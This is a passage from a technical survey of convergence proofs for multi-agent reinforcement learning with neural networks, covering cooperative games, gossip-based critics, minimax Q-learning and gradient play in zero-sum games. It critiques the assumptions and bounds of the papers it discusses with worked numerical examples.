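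(B,B) still attracts nearby policies when two infinitely wide linearised networks compute the players' log-odds, because x and y move at different speeds but still increase or decrease under the same conditions. Networks that start near the uniform policy reach (A,A) in this game, but they fail to do so if each player also has a third action that works exactly like B. Under uniform play, A then earns 1/3 and the other two actions each earn 0.4, so both players move away from A and end with a reward of 0.6.

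The bad local optimum arises because the players randomise independently. Central control alone does not remove it, since a single program that adjusts x and y along the gradient of J takes exactly the same steps. A learner that assigns a probability to each of the four joint actions has no bad local optimum, because J is linear in those four probabilities. A joint switch from (B,B) to (A,A) gains 0.4, but each player's separate switch loses 0.6. The separate changes add up to −1.2, so the one-point monotonicity used in the mirror descent proof fails.

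For tabular policies, Leonardos and colleagues proved what independent learning does guarantee. In a Markov potential game, the gradient of an agent's value with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of the potential Φ, which is J itself when the reward is shared. If all agents take simultaneous gradient steps of the same size, they therefore carry out gradient ascent on Φ without knowing it. Each agent needs only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. With exact gradients, at least one of the first T joint policies is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, where

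T = 16NγC²SAΦ_max / ((1−γ)⁵ε²).

Here N is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions available to any agent, and Φ_max the largest value of the potential. C is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of how often the policy visits the state to how often play starts there. For the two-state problem of the first section, where one agent controls each state and the starting state is random, the formula gives about 400 million iterations for ε = 1, although values in that problem never exceed 10. With sampled gradients and forced exploration, the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁶.

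A common interest weaker than a shared reward may not be enough to make a Markov game a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which one agent earns 2 in state 0 and the other earns 2 in state 1, whatever they do, and the state changes when their actions differ. Each state on its own is trivially a potential game, but the agents want to be in different states, so they in effect play matching pennies over the next state. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium, so it can't be a Markov potential game, since every Markov potential game has one.

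### Agents that act in sequence

The coordination problem disappears if the second player sees the first player's action before choosing. A joint policy then has the form π₁(a|s)π₂(b|s,a), which can represent any distribution over joint actions. The performance difference lemma splits accordingly. At each state, the advantage of the optimal joint policy over the current one is

Σ_a (π₁*(a) − π₁(a)) Q₁(a) + Σ_a π₁*(a) Σ_b (π₂*(b|a) − π₂(b|a)) Q(a,b),

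where Q₁(a) is the average of Q(a,b) over the second player's current response to a. Suppose the players are at (B,B) and the second player would also answer A with B. The first term is −0.6 and the second is +1, which gives the correct total of 0.4. With exact Q-values, mirror descent first teaches the second player to answer A with A. After that, A is worth 1 to the first player, who switches.

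*Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao et al., 2023) uses a decomposition of this kind for a multi-agent version of PPO. It proves that the joint policy converges to the global optimum at a sublinear rate. Each agent updates its own policy, but together the agents behave like a single agent that chooses its action one component at a time. With ten agents and two actions each, the last agent has to respond to 512 combinations of earlier actions in every state.

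### Many identical agents

Another way to obtain a single learner is to give every agent the same policy. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies identical agents whose team reward depends on how many agents are in each state but not on which ones. "Mean-field" here refers to the population of agents, not to the hidden units of a network. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Its state consists of one agent's own state and the distribution of all agents over states, and its action is a rule that assigns an action to every local state.

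With 100 agents and ten local states, counting the agents in each state reduces 10¹⁰⁰ joint states to about 4 × 10¹² possible counts. In the coordination game, a shared rule means that both players always make the same choice, so the learner compares rewards of 1 and 0.6 and picks 1. Sharing a rule can also lower the reward. If two agents in the same state earn 1 only when they act differently, they earn 0 with a shared rule and 1/2 on average with independent coin tosses, but would earn 1 with two different policies.

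The algorithm is the neural PPO of Liu and colleagues from the section on policy optimisation, with one change to the networks. The actor and critic apply the same two-layer ReLU network to each sampled agent and average the outputs, so the order of the agents does not matter. The N agents are independent samples from the population. Using finitely many of them adds an error of order 1/√N to the critic, in addition to the error from finite training, so the problem becomes easier as the number of agents grows.

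Li and colleagues prove that the best of K policies comes within order 1/√K of the mean-field optimum. For projection radii of 1, this requires on the order of K³ agents, a critic of width K² and an actor of width K⁶ + K⁴n², where n is the number of possible rules. For K = 100, that means a million agents. With five actions and ten local states, n is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so the K⁴n² term alone is about 10²². The proof also uses Liu and colleagues' lemma, which is missing the square root described earlier. Restoring it raises the number of agents to K⁶, or 10¹² at K = 100. The theorem does not bound the difference between the mean-field problem and the original problem with finitely many agents.

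In the experiments, agents had to cover a set of landmarks or push a ball to a target. With 6 to 200 agents, critics that averaged over agents learned faster or reached higher rewards than critics of about the same size based on ordinary or graph networks. For 15 or more agents, the researchers replaced PPO with MADDPG, an off-policy method, because it learned faster. These runs support the network design but do not test the algorithm in the theorem.

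*Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gu et al., 2021) places the agents on a network of states and keeps learning more local, since each team needs information only from neighbouring states during training. Its neural actor-critic method relies on a state's influence on a team's Q-function decaying exponentially with distance. If influence travels one link per step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, states more than k links away can change a Q-value by at most γ^(k+1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, k must be at least 43 to bring this bound below 0.1, so in a small network each team would need information from every state.

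### Gossip between deep critics

In networked problems, each agent has a private reward and the team maximises the average. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, combine such a problem with deep ReLU networks. Every agent sees the full state and the joint action. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Each agent trains its own critic with K projected TD steps on its private reward, and averages the weights over training.
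2. The agents gossip, which means that each repeatedly replaces its critic's weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' weights.
3. The agents collect M further samples, compute their TD errors and gossip about those as well.
4. Each agent multiplies the shared errors by the gradient of its own log-probabilities and takes a step of length α/t in round t.

If the critics are linear and no projection intervenes, the critic with the average weights follows exactly the same path as a central critic trained on the average reward, because the TD update is linear in the weights and the reward. This does not hold for nonlinear networks. For example, if one agent's network is max(0,w) with w = 1 and another's has w = −1, their average output is 0.5, but the network with the average weight outputs 0. Zhang and colleagues compare the averaged network with a central critic, but bound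 the distance between them only by the size of the projection ball.

Their theorem bounds the gap between the final policy and the best one by the sum of the terms below, ignoring constants and logarithms. D is the number of trained layers, m the width, g the number of gossip rounds, and η the smallest weight in the averaging.

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T | Finitely many policy updates | More updates |
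| √ε_bias | Advantages that the policies' gradients cannot express | Nothing in the algorithm |
| ε_critic | Values that the critic cannot represent | A richer critic |
| N^(1/2)M^(−1/2) | Finite batches | Larger batches |
| N^(3/2)m^(1/32)D^(−11/2)(1−η^(N−1))^g | Incomplete gossip | More gossip |
| N^(1/2)m^(1/32)D^(−11/2) | Averaging nonlinear networks | A smaller width |
| N^(1/2)m^(1/32)D^(−7/2)K^(−1/4) | Unfinished critic training | More TD steps |
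| N^(1/2)m^(−1/24)D^(−4) | Finite width | A larger width |

The O(1/T) rate thus describes only the first term. Halving the last term takes about 17 million times as many units, which increases the averaging term by 68%. More training or gossip does not reduce the averaging term. Zhang and colleagues call its growth with width "somewhat surprising" in their appendix, but leave the term out when they calculate how many samples the algorithm needs. A better proof could probably remove it, because wide networks are nearly linear inside the ball.

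A second problem with the sample count is that K is too small. The paper sets K proportional to N^(1/2)/ε and obtains a total of order N²/ε³. But the critic's error falls only as K^(−1/4), so reaching ε requires K of order N²/ε⁴ and a total of order N³/ε⁵.

The bound on gossip, in contrast, is far too pessimistic. For a ring of ten agents that each give weight 1/3 to themselves and to each neighbour, it guarantees a tenfold reduction in disagreement only after about 45,000 rounds, but about 17 are enough.

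The terms in D suggest that deeper networks are better, which the paper presents as a practical insight. But the projection radius is also chosen to shrink as D^(−6). Going from 5 to 40 layers reduces it by a factor of about 262,000, so the critic can hardly move from its random initial function. A critic this restricted would normally fit the true values badly. The theorem doesn't show this loss because it is included in ε_critic, which is treated as a constant.

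A more serious problem concerns the signal that trains the actor. The algorithm uses the error

δ = Q̂(s,a) − r − γQ̂(s′,a′),

and the proof treats its mean as the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). But the Bellman equation says that if the critic is exact and r is the average reward, the mean of δ is zero for every state and action. The better the critic, the less the expected update says about which actions are good. The error r + γQ̂(s′,a′) − V̂(s), where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions, would have the right mean. As printed, the algorithm does not have the convergence rate that the theorem states.

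### The Fisher matrix assumption

The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses gradient dominance to show that a small gradient implies a good policy, as does the single-agent proof by Gaur and colleagues. This step assumes that the score ψ, the gradient of log π with respect to all policy parameters, has length at most 1, and that every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix E[ψψᵀ] is at least some μ > 0 for every policy.

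The eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of ψ, which is at most 1, so with n parameters, μ is at most 1/n. In the default experiment, two agents have networks of width 20 with 5 hidden layers, so they have more than 4,000 parameters between them and μ is below 1/4,000. The theorem sets α to 4.95/μ, or at least 19,800, whereas the experiments used learning rates of at most 0.005. The 1/T term contains α², which is at least 3.9 × 10⁸. The bound also multiplies all the errors in the update direction by α, which grows at least as fast as m². This turns the m^(−1/24) term into at least m^(47/24), so the bound gets worse as width increases.

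For these networks, μ is zero at any width. Doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next leaves the policy unchanged, so the score is always zero in some direction. The Fisher matrix, like the matrix Σ in Ke and colleagues' proof, is also singular in any finite problem with more parameters than state-action pairs. Their weaker assumption about the smallest non-zero eigenvalue would avoid both problems. But even this eigenvalue cannot stay above a positive constant as a softmax policy approaches a deterministic one. With two actions and a single log-odds parameter, it is π(1−π), which is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.0099 at π = 0.99.

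The coordination game is also a problem for gradient dominance. At x = y = 0.375, both slopes of J are zero, but the reward is only 0.375 when 1 is possible. The Fisher matrix of the two log-odds is well-conditioned there, with both eigenvalues equal to 0.23. The theorem accounts for this case through ε_bias, the mean squared error of the score's best approximation to the advantages, measured under the optimal policy's actions. Each agent's score depends only on its own action, so any such approximation is a sum of one function of the first action and one of the second. At this point in the game, the best sum is zero everywhere, while the advantage of (A,A) is 0.625. The square root of ε_bias is therefore 0.625, which is the entire gap to the optimum, and widening the network does not reduce it.

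Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's immediate reward depends only on its own action, which excludes this game as stated. But the same difficulty arises if the joint action determines the next state and the agents receive the payoffs there. Their theorem therefore guarantees a policy near the team optimum only in problems where agents with separate policies already face no coordination trap.

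The experiments do not settle these issues. In the main experiment, two agents on a 13 × 5 grid had to cover two landmarks, with a new start every 10 steps and 100 repetitions of each setting. Performance improved with more gossip, more layers and more samples per round, and fell with more agents. Widths of 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results, but the theory concerns much wider networks. By default, the critic took only one TD step per round, so it was never close to the exact critic for which the actor's signal vanishes. Learning failed when Q-values replaced the TD errors, although the Q-value form of the policy gradient is the mathematically valid one.

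In a second experiment, three small language models learned from three different reward models. The average reward rose over training, but every dialogue started from the same question and lasted only three turns.

### A distributed critic with local actors

In *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, Dai, Mo and colleagues (2025) also let every agent see the full state and the joint action, while each agent's reward stays private. The agents average critic weights with their neighbours at every TD step instead of after training. The communication network may change over time, as long as its links over any window of a fixed length together connect all agents. After the critics have trained, each agent updates its policy from its own critic without further communication.

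Both networks have one hidden layer with m units per agent. The critic is

Q̂(s,a) = (mN)^(−p) Σ b_r · max(0, W_r·x_i),

where the sum runs over all mN units. Each unit belongs to one agent i, and its input x_i encodes the state and that agent's action. The exponent p is greater than 1/2, unlike the usual 1/2 of the lazy regime. The authors chose it because private rewards differ from the average reward, and with p = 1/2 their proof leaves an error from this difference that does not shrink with width.

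The factor removes this error by shrinking the gradient, which also shrinks the useful signal. The gradient of Q̂ has length at most (mN)^(1/2−p), so the output can change by at most B(mN)^(1/2−p) over a ball of radius B. For p = 3/4 and B = 1, this bound is 0.1 with 10,000 units in total and 0.01 with 100 million. The initial output shrinks at the same rate, so the critic's output tends to zero as the network widens, whatever the true values are.

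This makes the convergence theorem for the critic uninformative. Under the settings above, the theorem requires on the order of 100 TD steps, and at γ = 0.9 the leading term of its error bound is then 48. But an untrained critic is already within 0.01 of the target in squared distance, because both lie in the same small class of functions.

The actor has the same problem. For six agents and the same settings, every policy in the ball gives each of two actions a probability within about 0.01 of its initial value, which is close to 0.5. Reaching a probability of 0.99 would require a radius of about 138.

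The radius B does not grow with width in any of the theorems. If B grew as (mN)^(p−1/2), which would keep the possible change in output constant, the width term in the final bound, B^(9/4)m^((1−2p)/8)N^((3−2p)/8), would grow as m^(2p−1). The proof fails whether B grows or stays fixed. With B fixed, it also assumes that wide networks in the ball can approximate a class of functions that stays the same size as m grows, which is true for p = 1/2 but not for larger p. A proof for p = 1/2 may be possible, because differences between private rewards nearly cancel when almost linear critics are averaged.

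In the final theorem, "global" means that the reward gap between the learned policies and the best policy the networks can represent inside the ball, averaged over K policies, tends to zero. The gap shrinks as 1/√K, apart from errors due to sampling, the critic and finite width. If the ball's radius B stays fixed as the width grows, all policies in the ball become nearly uniform, so the gap disappears even without learning.

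The theorem also assumes that the Q-function of every policy in the run belongs to the limiting class of networks. Since each hidden unit receives only one agent's action, every function in this class is a sum of one term per agent. The coordination game's Q-function is not such a sum. Under uniform play, the closest sum gives 0.6 for (A,A), 0.4 for the two mismatches and 0.2 for (B,B), so it wrongly ranks a mismatch above (B,B). When the assumption holds, an agent's best action in a given state does not depend on what the others do at that moment.

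In the simulations by Dai and colleagues, six robots moved along paths to a destination. Each step carried a penalty of 0.5, and robots that used the same path at the same time received a further penalty of up to 0.5. The algorithm came close to the reward of a centralised method with exact gradients and took less computing time. Cutting off two robots from communication made the results worse, especially when those two held important positions in the communication network.

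The theorem does not cover these problems, because the collision cost depends on how many robots move together. In the network with a single path, sending all six robots at once gives an average cost of 1 per robot. Holding one back for a step lowers the average to 0.92 at γ = 0.9, so the robots do better if they take different roles. In the larger network, the learned probabilities of moving forward also approached 1, which a wide neural network with p above 1/2 and a small fixed ball could not produce.

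### Several learners or one

The results differ in how much the agents have to share.

| Result | What each agent observes | What it communicates | Several learners or one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | State, own action, own reward | Nothing | Several |
| Zhao and colleagues | State and the actions of earlier agents | Its action, before later agents choose | One, acting in sequence |
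| Li and colleagues | Own state, a sample of other agents' states, team reward | Its data, through shared networks | One |
| Gu and colleagues | States near its own | Local information during training | Several teams with overlapping information |
| Zhang and colleagues | State, joint action, own reward | Critic weights and TD errors | One critic in several copies, with separate actors |
| Dai and colleagues | State, joint action, own reward | Critic weights at every TD step | One critic in several copies, with separate actors |

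In both 2025 algorithms, the agents keep their policies fixed while the critics train, so the true values that the critics estimate do not change during that training. Apart from the private rewards, this is close to a single actor-critic learner whose computation is spread over several machines. Its policy still consists of independent parts, so it can end at a suboptimal equilibrium. Among these results, only the tabular theorem of Leonardos and colleagues covers agents that share nothing during training.

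## Proofs for zero-sum Markov games that solve a matrix game at each state

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum Markov game have the same value, so a learner does not have to choose between them. It can use Q-learning but replace the maximum over actions with the value of a matrix game. The update is then a contraction, as in the single-agent proofs. However, the learner must solve a matrix game at each state, which requires knowing both players' actions.

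### Shapley's operator

Let Q(s,a,b) be the first player's expected discounted reward after the players choose a and b in state s. In each state, Q is a matrix M with one row for each action of the first player and one column for each action of the second. If the players mix their actions with probabilities x and y, the first player expects xᵀMy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of the two optimisations does not matter:

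val(M) = max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy.

A linear program computes this value in polynomial time. In *Stochastic Games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley used it to define the minimax Bellman operator:

(HQ)(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ E[ val(Q(s′,·,·)) ].

To show that H is a contraction, suppose that two matrices M and M′ differ by at most c in every entry. The probabilities add up to 1, so xᵀMy ≤ xᵀM′y + c for every x and y. Minimising over y and then maximising over x preserves the inequality, so val(M) ≤ val(M′) + c. Exchanging the matrices gives the reverse bound, so the two values differ by at most c. H therefore multiplies the largest difference between two Q-functions by at most γ, so it has a unique fixed point Q*. At γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce an error of 10 to below 0.1. In a zero-sum game, a payoff change of 0.01 can move the value by at most 0.01, whereas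 it could move the target by 4 in the Hawk-Dove example.

Suppose the estimates at the next state are as follows.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 3 | 0 |
| **a₂** | 1 | 2 |

The first player gets 1.5 on average against either column by choosing a₁ with probability 1/4, and the second player holds it to 1.5 in either row by choosing each column with probability 1/2, so the value of the game is 1.5. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, and a step of size 0.1 moves an estimate of 2 to 2.035.

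An accurate Q-function also gives good policies. Suppose Q̂ is within e of Q* everywhere, and both players use the equilibrium strategies of the matrix Q̂(s,·,·) in each state s. Then each player loses at most 2e/(1−γ) relative to the value of the game, even against a best response. The Nash gap is therefore at most 4e/(1−γ), which is 0.4 for e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. These bounds require Q̂ to be accurate in every state, but neural value-learning theorems usually bound only an average error over the data.

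### Minimax Q-learning with a wide network

Michael Littman turned Shapley's operator into a learning rule, minimax-Q, in 1994. Ke and colleagues analyse a neural version with the same deep, smooth networks and projection as in their TD theorem. The network receives the state and both actions, and the data come from one trajectory under a fixed pair of exploration policies. Apart from logarithms, the squared distance between the linearised network's predictions and the projected solution is at most of order

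1/(ν²λ₀²T) + 1/(νλ₀√m).

This is their TD bound with ν in place of 1−γ, so reaching an error of ε again requires about 1/ε samples and a width of order 1/ε².

The constant ν comes from the two-player form of the exploration condition for single-agent Q-learning. The proof requires this condition because Shapley's operator shrinks the largest error, but not necessarily the mean squared error over the data. If the two players have k₁ and k₂ actions, uniform exploration satisfies the condition whenever γ is below 1/√(k₁k₂), and with a flexible class no exploration policy can raise this limit. With two actions each, the limit is 0.5, and at γ = 0.4 the largest ν is 0.2.

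A more basic problem is that the target uses the maximum over the first player's single actions of the minimum over the second player's single actions, without allowing either player to mix. In the matrix above, the smallest entries of the two rows are 0 and 1, so this rule gives 1 instead of 1.5. The target becomes 1.9, and the estimate of 2 falls to 1.99 when it should rise to 2.035.

Training does not remove the error. In repeated matching pennies with γ = 0.4 and uniform exploration, the condition holds and the true value is 0, but the rule's fixed point satisfies V = −1 + 0.4V, so V is about −1.67. The rule solves a different game, in which the second player sees the first player's action before choosing. It still gives the right answer when each state's matrix at Q* has an equilibrium in single actions, as in turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state.

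The proof can probably be repaired. Let x and y be equilibrium strategies for M, and x′ and y′ for M′. Then

x′ᵀ(M−M′)y ≤ val(M) − val(M′) ≤ xᵀ(M−M′)y′.

Ke and colleagues use the same pair of inequalities for single actions. With mixed strategies, the condition on exploration would involve averages over action pairs, and uniform exploration would still satisfy it for γ below 1/√(k₁k₂). The rest of the argument appears to carry over. The theorem would still bound only the distance to a solution within the linear class, and bounding the Nash gap would need further assumptions about approximation and coverage.

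### Minimax-DQN

The Minimax-DQN algorithm in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan et al., 2019) instead freezes the targets in each round. It computes them from the values of the matrix games and fits a deep ReLU network to them by regression, so each round approximately applies Shapley's operator. Part of the distance from equilibrium play shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds, and the rest comes from fitting a network to finite data.

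The proof assumes that each regression finds the best-fitting network, so it does not require the network to stay close to a linear model. It does not show whether gradient descent would find that best-fitting network. It also assumes that the data cover the relevant states and actions. For two-layer networks in the single-agent case, Ke and colleagues say that this kind of repeated regression needs about 1/ε samples, but they consider it inefficient because each round must solve a regression problem accurately.

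### Exploring for both players first

The results so far assume data from good exploration policies. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations*, prove that an algorithm can collect such data itself in games with episodes of H steps. It first explores without rewards, then computes an equilibrium once it receives a reward function.

During exploration, the algorithm treats each pair (a,b) as a single action and looks for pairs whose outcomes are uncertain. If φ(z) is the gradient of a two-layer network at z = (s,a,b), the uncertainty at z is

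w(z) = [ φ(z)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(z) ]^(1/2), with Λ = λI + Σ φ(z_i)φ(z_i)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over earlier data from the same step of the episode. If the gradients at different inputs are at right angles and have length 1, then w(z) = 1/√(λ+n) after n visits to z. With λ = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 visits. The algorithm uses a multiple of w as an artificial reward, so both players cooperate to reach unfamiliar situations.

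In the planning phase, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It computes one Q-function with the uncertainty added and another with it subtracted, and solves a zero-sum matrix game for each. The first player takes its strategy from the upper estimate and the second from the lower one. The Nash gap depends on how much uncertainty each player's policy could encounter against a best response. The exploration phase has already made this uncertainty small for the joint policy that encounters the most, so it is small for every pair of policies.

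Qiu and colleagues obtain a Nash gap of ε after about 1/ε² episodes if the eigenvalues of the network's kernel are zero beyond some rank or decay exponentially. For a ReLU network on a continuous sphere of inputs, the eigenvalues decay only polynomially. In a finite game with S states and A and B actions for the two players, the rank is at most SAB. The kernel form of the result then requires on the order of H⁶(SAB)³/ε² episodes, whereas an earlier tabular method needs H⁴SAB/ε². For H = S = 10 and two actions per player, these are 6.4 × 10¹⁰/ε² and 4 × 10⁵/ε².

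The width must grow as K¹⁹H¹⁴, where K is the number of episodes. If H = 10 and the hidden constant is 1, the bound on the Nash gap takes at least 7 × 10¹⁰ episodes to fall below 1, and the required width is then more than 10²²⁰ units. The theorem also assumes that an oracle finds the global minimum of each regression problem. The expected next value of every function of the state must also belong to the class of infinitely wide linearised networks, which is a strong assumption about the environment.

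### Exploring while playing

An algorithm can also explore while it improves its policies. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops such a method for linear features. The method relies on optimism, which means acting as if every uncertain outcome were as favourable as the data allow. Because the two players have opposed interests, it uses an upper estimate U of the Q-function for the first player and a lower estimate L for the second.

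The matrix game at each state is then no longer zero-sum. If the estimate is M with uncertainty u, the first player maximises M + u and the second maximises −M + u. The two payoffs add up to 2u, so both players have an incentive to choose uncertain action pairs. Computing a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard in general, so Xie and colleagues compute a coarse correlated equilibrium instead.

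A coarse correlated equilibrium is enough because of how it bounds the Nash gap. Let σ be such an equilibrium, and let each player's policy be its own part of σ. Since the first player cannot raise its average of U by deviating, the average of U under σ is at least as high as anything the first player could earn against the second player's policy. Similarly, the average of L is at most what the first player's policy earns against a best response. Working backwards through the steps, the Nash gap at each state satisfies

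gap ≤ E_σ[ U(a,b) − L(a,b) ].

The players draw their joint action from σ during training, so they sample the action pairs that determine this bound, and the new data tighten it. With two separate zero-sum games, as in the planning phase of Qiu and colleagues, the gap would instead depend on action pairs that occur only when one player deviates to a best response, and the algorithm might never try those pairs.

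The method does not have to learn every payoff. Suppose three payoffs in a 2×2 game are known to be 0, and the fourth, for (a₁,b₁), could be anything from −1 to 1. If σ selects (a₁,b₁), the bound is 2, and the players learn the unknown payoff. But σ may also select (a₂,b₂), where the bound is 0. That pair is an equilibrium whatever the unknown payoff is, because neither player can reach (a₁,b₁) by deviating alone.

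For d features and T time steps in total, Xie and colleagues bound the sum of the Nash gaps by order √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors. A small change in the payoffs can cause a large change in a coarse correlated equilibrium, so they round the estimates before solving the matrix game. This limits the number of different games that the proof must cover.

*Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to kernels and deep networks. The paper assumes that the rewards are known and that a function in the kernel's class gives the transition probabilities. Its algorithm chooses the model whose expected next values best match the estimated values of the observed next states. In the kernel case, the Nash gaps add up to at most order ΓH²√T, where T is now the number of episodes and Γ measures the effective number of features. Reaching an average gap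 of ε thus takes about H⁴Γ²/ε² episodes.

The learner can also determine which of its policies to keep, unlike in many of the policy optimisation theorems. It computes upper and lower values at the initial state, and their difference bounds the Nash gap, so it can choose the episode with the smallest difference.

The neural version, NeuralCCE-VTR, treats a deep network as a kernel model with a small error. The features are the network's gradients at initialisation, and the error is the gap between the network and its linear approximation. Li and colleagues bound this error by order m^(−1/6) for a network of width m, up to factors that depend on the depth, the number of states and the distance the weights move. As printed, the main theorem keeps the √T rate only if m grows as T¹², although this error bound would require m to grow only as T³.

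The conditions also conflict in very wide networks. The error bound requires the true weights to lie within a distance of order (log m)^(−3/2) of their initial values, and the features have bounded length. With a fixed number of states and layers, all predicted transition probabilities would therefore tend to zero as the width grows, although they must add up to 1. Measuring the distance in units of 1/√m, as is common for such networks, would probably resolve this. The algorithm must also find the global minimum of each regression problem and sum the network's output over every possible next state. That sum takes a lot of computation in a large game.

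### Policy gradient with tables and linear functions

Policy-based methods can avoid solving a matrix game at each state. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) proves convergence for two players who use tabular policies and see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. One player has to learn much more slowly than the other. The faster player then stays close to a best response, so the slower player in effect minimises its worst-case loss. This argument uses gradient dominance, which holds for each player separately.

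Matching pennies shows how the different speeds help. Suppose the slower player chooses x and loses xy, while the faster player chooses y and always best responds. Then y is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the slower player always moves towards x = 0 and ends up within about one step of it. At equal speeds, the players would circle instead. The faster player keeps switching between its two pure strategies, so its own policy does not approach the equilibrium. The theorem therefore covers the slower player's policies, on average over training.

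*Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhao et al., 2021) extends natural policy gradient to these games with function approximation. Its bound separates the effects of the number of samples, the number of iterations, data coverage and approximation error. A neural version would require a proof that training keeps the approximation error small for every policy that arises.

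The single-agent theorem for neural natural policy gradient could in principle be applied to each best response, since computing one is a single-agent problem. But the theorem requires very large networks and sample sizes for even one best response, and the procedure needs a new best response whenever the other player's policy changes. The data coverage assumption would also have to hold for best responses to every policy in the run. If both networks keep training instead of restarting, a proof also has to show that their weights stay near initialisation.

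### One procedure for two players

Among the value-based results, those for networks all use a central procedure.

| Result | Approximation | Source of the data | Problem solved at each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Deep smooth network | Fixed pair of policies | Max–min over single actions |
| Minimax-DQN | Deep ReLU network, best fit assumed | Fixed distribution | Zero-sum matrix game |
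| Qiu and colleagues | Two-layer network, best fit assumed | Joint exploration | Two zero-sum matrix games |
| Xie and colleagues | Linear features | Joint play | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Li and colleagues | Deep network, best fit assumed | Joint play | Coarse correlated equilibrium |

In a zero-sum game, each player could run an identical copy of this central procedure, because each can infer the other's reward from its own, and equilibrium strategies computed separately form an equilibrium together. But each copy would have to observe the opponent's actions and use the same data. The exploration methods require more. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the players cooperate to reach unfamiliar states, which a real opponent might refuse to do. The methods based on coarse correlated equilibria need a shared random signal during training, although the final policies do not.

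Xie and colleagues also treat a single learner against an arbitrary opponent. The learner must still observe the opponent's actions, and its total reward falls short of the value of the game by at most order √(d³H³T). This bound on reward does not imply that either player's policy converges to an equilibrium.

These theorems extend the single-agent proof to zero-sum games by changing the Bellman operator of a single learner. The contraction applies to that learner's estimates of Q, not to the policies of two networks that each follow their own gradient.

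## Proofs for two networks trained against each other by gradient steps

Whatever the width of the networks, simultaneous gradient steps in matching pennies circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. Existing convergence proofs therefore add a term to the payoff that pulls each player back, let one player learn faster than the other, or average over past play. Nearly all of these proofs are for games with a single state.

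### Hidden convexity

Let z and w be the outputs of the two players' networks on a fixed set of inputs. The first player minimises a loss L(z,w) and the second maximises it. The game is hidden convex–concave if L is convex in z and concave in w, although it is usually neither in the networks' weights. Matching pennies, with payoff xy, is a borderline case because the payoff is linear in each output. A penalty adds curvature:

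L(x,y) = μx²/2 + xy − μy²/2.

If both networks have a constant neural tangent kernel of value k, gradient flow gives

dx/dt = −k(μx + y), dy/dt = k(x − μy),

and x² + y² shrinks at the rate 2μk. At μ = 0.1 the players still circle, but their distance from equilibrium falls by 47% per turn. Simultaneous steps of size η also converge as long as ηk is below 2μ/(1+μ²), or about 0.2. The penalty usually moves the equilibrium. With the payoff x(y − 0.5), for example, it moves from (0, 0.5) to about (0.05, 0.495).

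The same argument works for many outputs. Suppose that L has curvature of at least μ in every direction of z, and at most −μ in every direction of w, with an equilibrium at (z*,w*). Let the kernels K₁ and K₂ be constant and invertible, and measure the error by

U = (z−z*)ᵀK₁⁻¹(z−z*) + (w−w*)ᵀK₂⁻¹(w−w*).

The kernels cancel in the derivative, as they did in the function-space proof for TD learning:

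dU/dt = −2[ ∇_zL·(z−z*) − ∇_wL·(w−w*) ] ≤ −2μ( ‖z−z*‖² + ‖w−w*‖² ).

Two infinitely wide linearised networks therefore reach the equilibrium of such a game even if they train simultaneously and at the same speed. A proof for finite networks has to control how the kernels change.

### The two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis allow for changing kernels through the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires, for all weights θ and φ,

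‖∇_θL‖² ≥ 2μ_θ ( L(θ,φ) − min over θ′ of L(θ′,φ) ),

‖∇_φL‖² ≥ 2μ_φ ( max over φ′ of L(θ,φ′) − L(θ,φ) ).

Each player's gradient can then be small only if that player has little to gain, so any point where both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium. The condition follows from hidden convexity if the networks' Jacobians are well-conditioned. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the first player's outputs with respect to its weights. The chain rule gives ∇_θL = Jᵀ∇_zL, so the condition holds with μ_θ = μσ², where σ is the smallest singular value of J. The smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is σ².

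The condition fails when the singular value is too small. Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁w₂ and has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which is strongly convex in the output. The squared singular value σ² is w₁² + w₂², which is 1.25 at (1, 0.5) and 0.02 at (0.1, 0.1). At (0, 0) it is zero, and training stops there with a loss of 1/2.

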